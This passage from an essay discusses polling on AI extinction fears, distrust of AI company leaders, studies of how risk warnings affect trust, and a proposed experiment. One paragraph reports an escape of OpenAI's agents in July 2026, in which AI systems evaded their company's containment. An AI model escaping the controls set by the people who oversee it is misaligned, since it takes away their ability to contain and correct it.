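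The auditors are the most promising part, because they could give the public something to rely on besides a company's word. That would depend on who chooses them, whether they can publish their findings, and what happens to a company that fails an audit. Polls can't measure any effect yet, because the deadline for hiring the auditors hasn't passed.

### Believing the danger and doubting the messenger

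In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, and 74% of the same respondents had little or no trust in AI company leaders. At least 47% must have given both answers (73 + 74 − 100), so about half the country shares a fear that several AI company leaders have voiced but doesn't trust AI company leaders.

People can believe a warning and still lose trust in the person who gives it, because trust depends on whether that person will act in other people's interests, as well as on honesty and expertise. If a company head says that his product might kill everyone, a listener may think he is honest but lose all confidence in his intentions. Her belief in the warning would then lead her to tell a pollster that she has no trust in him.

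Distrust can also increase fear, since people who already distrust a company have more reason to fear what it builds. Reassuring them may not help. Commenting on Zuckerberg's optimistic essay about AI, Brandom wrote that "the fact that Zuckerberg isn't worried makes me more worried". When Engagious tested an optimistic script about AI, participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. Company heads would probably not gain much trust by promising miracles instead of warning people.

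A single event can also raise both alarm and distrust. The escape of OpenAI's agents showed that AI systems can behave dangerously and that a leading company had failed to contain them. It could easily explain a rise in alarm and distrust after July 2026, even if the warnings had no effect. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) studies both perceived risk and trust in companies and government, but a correlation between the two can't show which of these explanations is right.

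### Experiments on warnings and trust

Warnings can lower trust in a product. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), researchers randomly showed people different kinds of information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions. On a five-point scale, trust in the chatbots averaged 2.73 among the 384 people who saw any of this information and 3.13 among the 116 who didn't, a moderate difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The information didn't clearly change how confident people felt about deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

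But it is sensible to trust a chatbot less after learning about its mistakes, and this loss of trust doesn't show whether people thought better or worse of whoever told them. For example, a patient who gets a leaflet on side effects from a doctor may trust the drug less but the doctor more.

None of the other studies quite addresses the question. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had no question about whether the audience trusted the speaker. Zhang's Chinese experiment, which varied who announced a risk, comes closest, and an analysis of its public data could provide the first real evidence on it.

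The claims that extinction warnings and signature lists make people trust the warners less are both untested. A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could randomly show people a warning from a company head who is still building AI, the same warning from someone who has resigned, the same warning with a long list of signatories, or no warning at all. They would then ask separately how likely the danger is, whether the speaker is honest, and whether he can be relied on to act responsibly. With about 400 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, less than half the size of the effect in the chatbot study.
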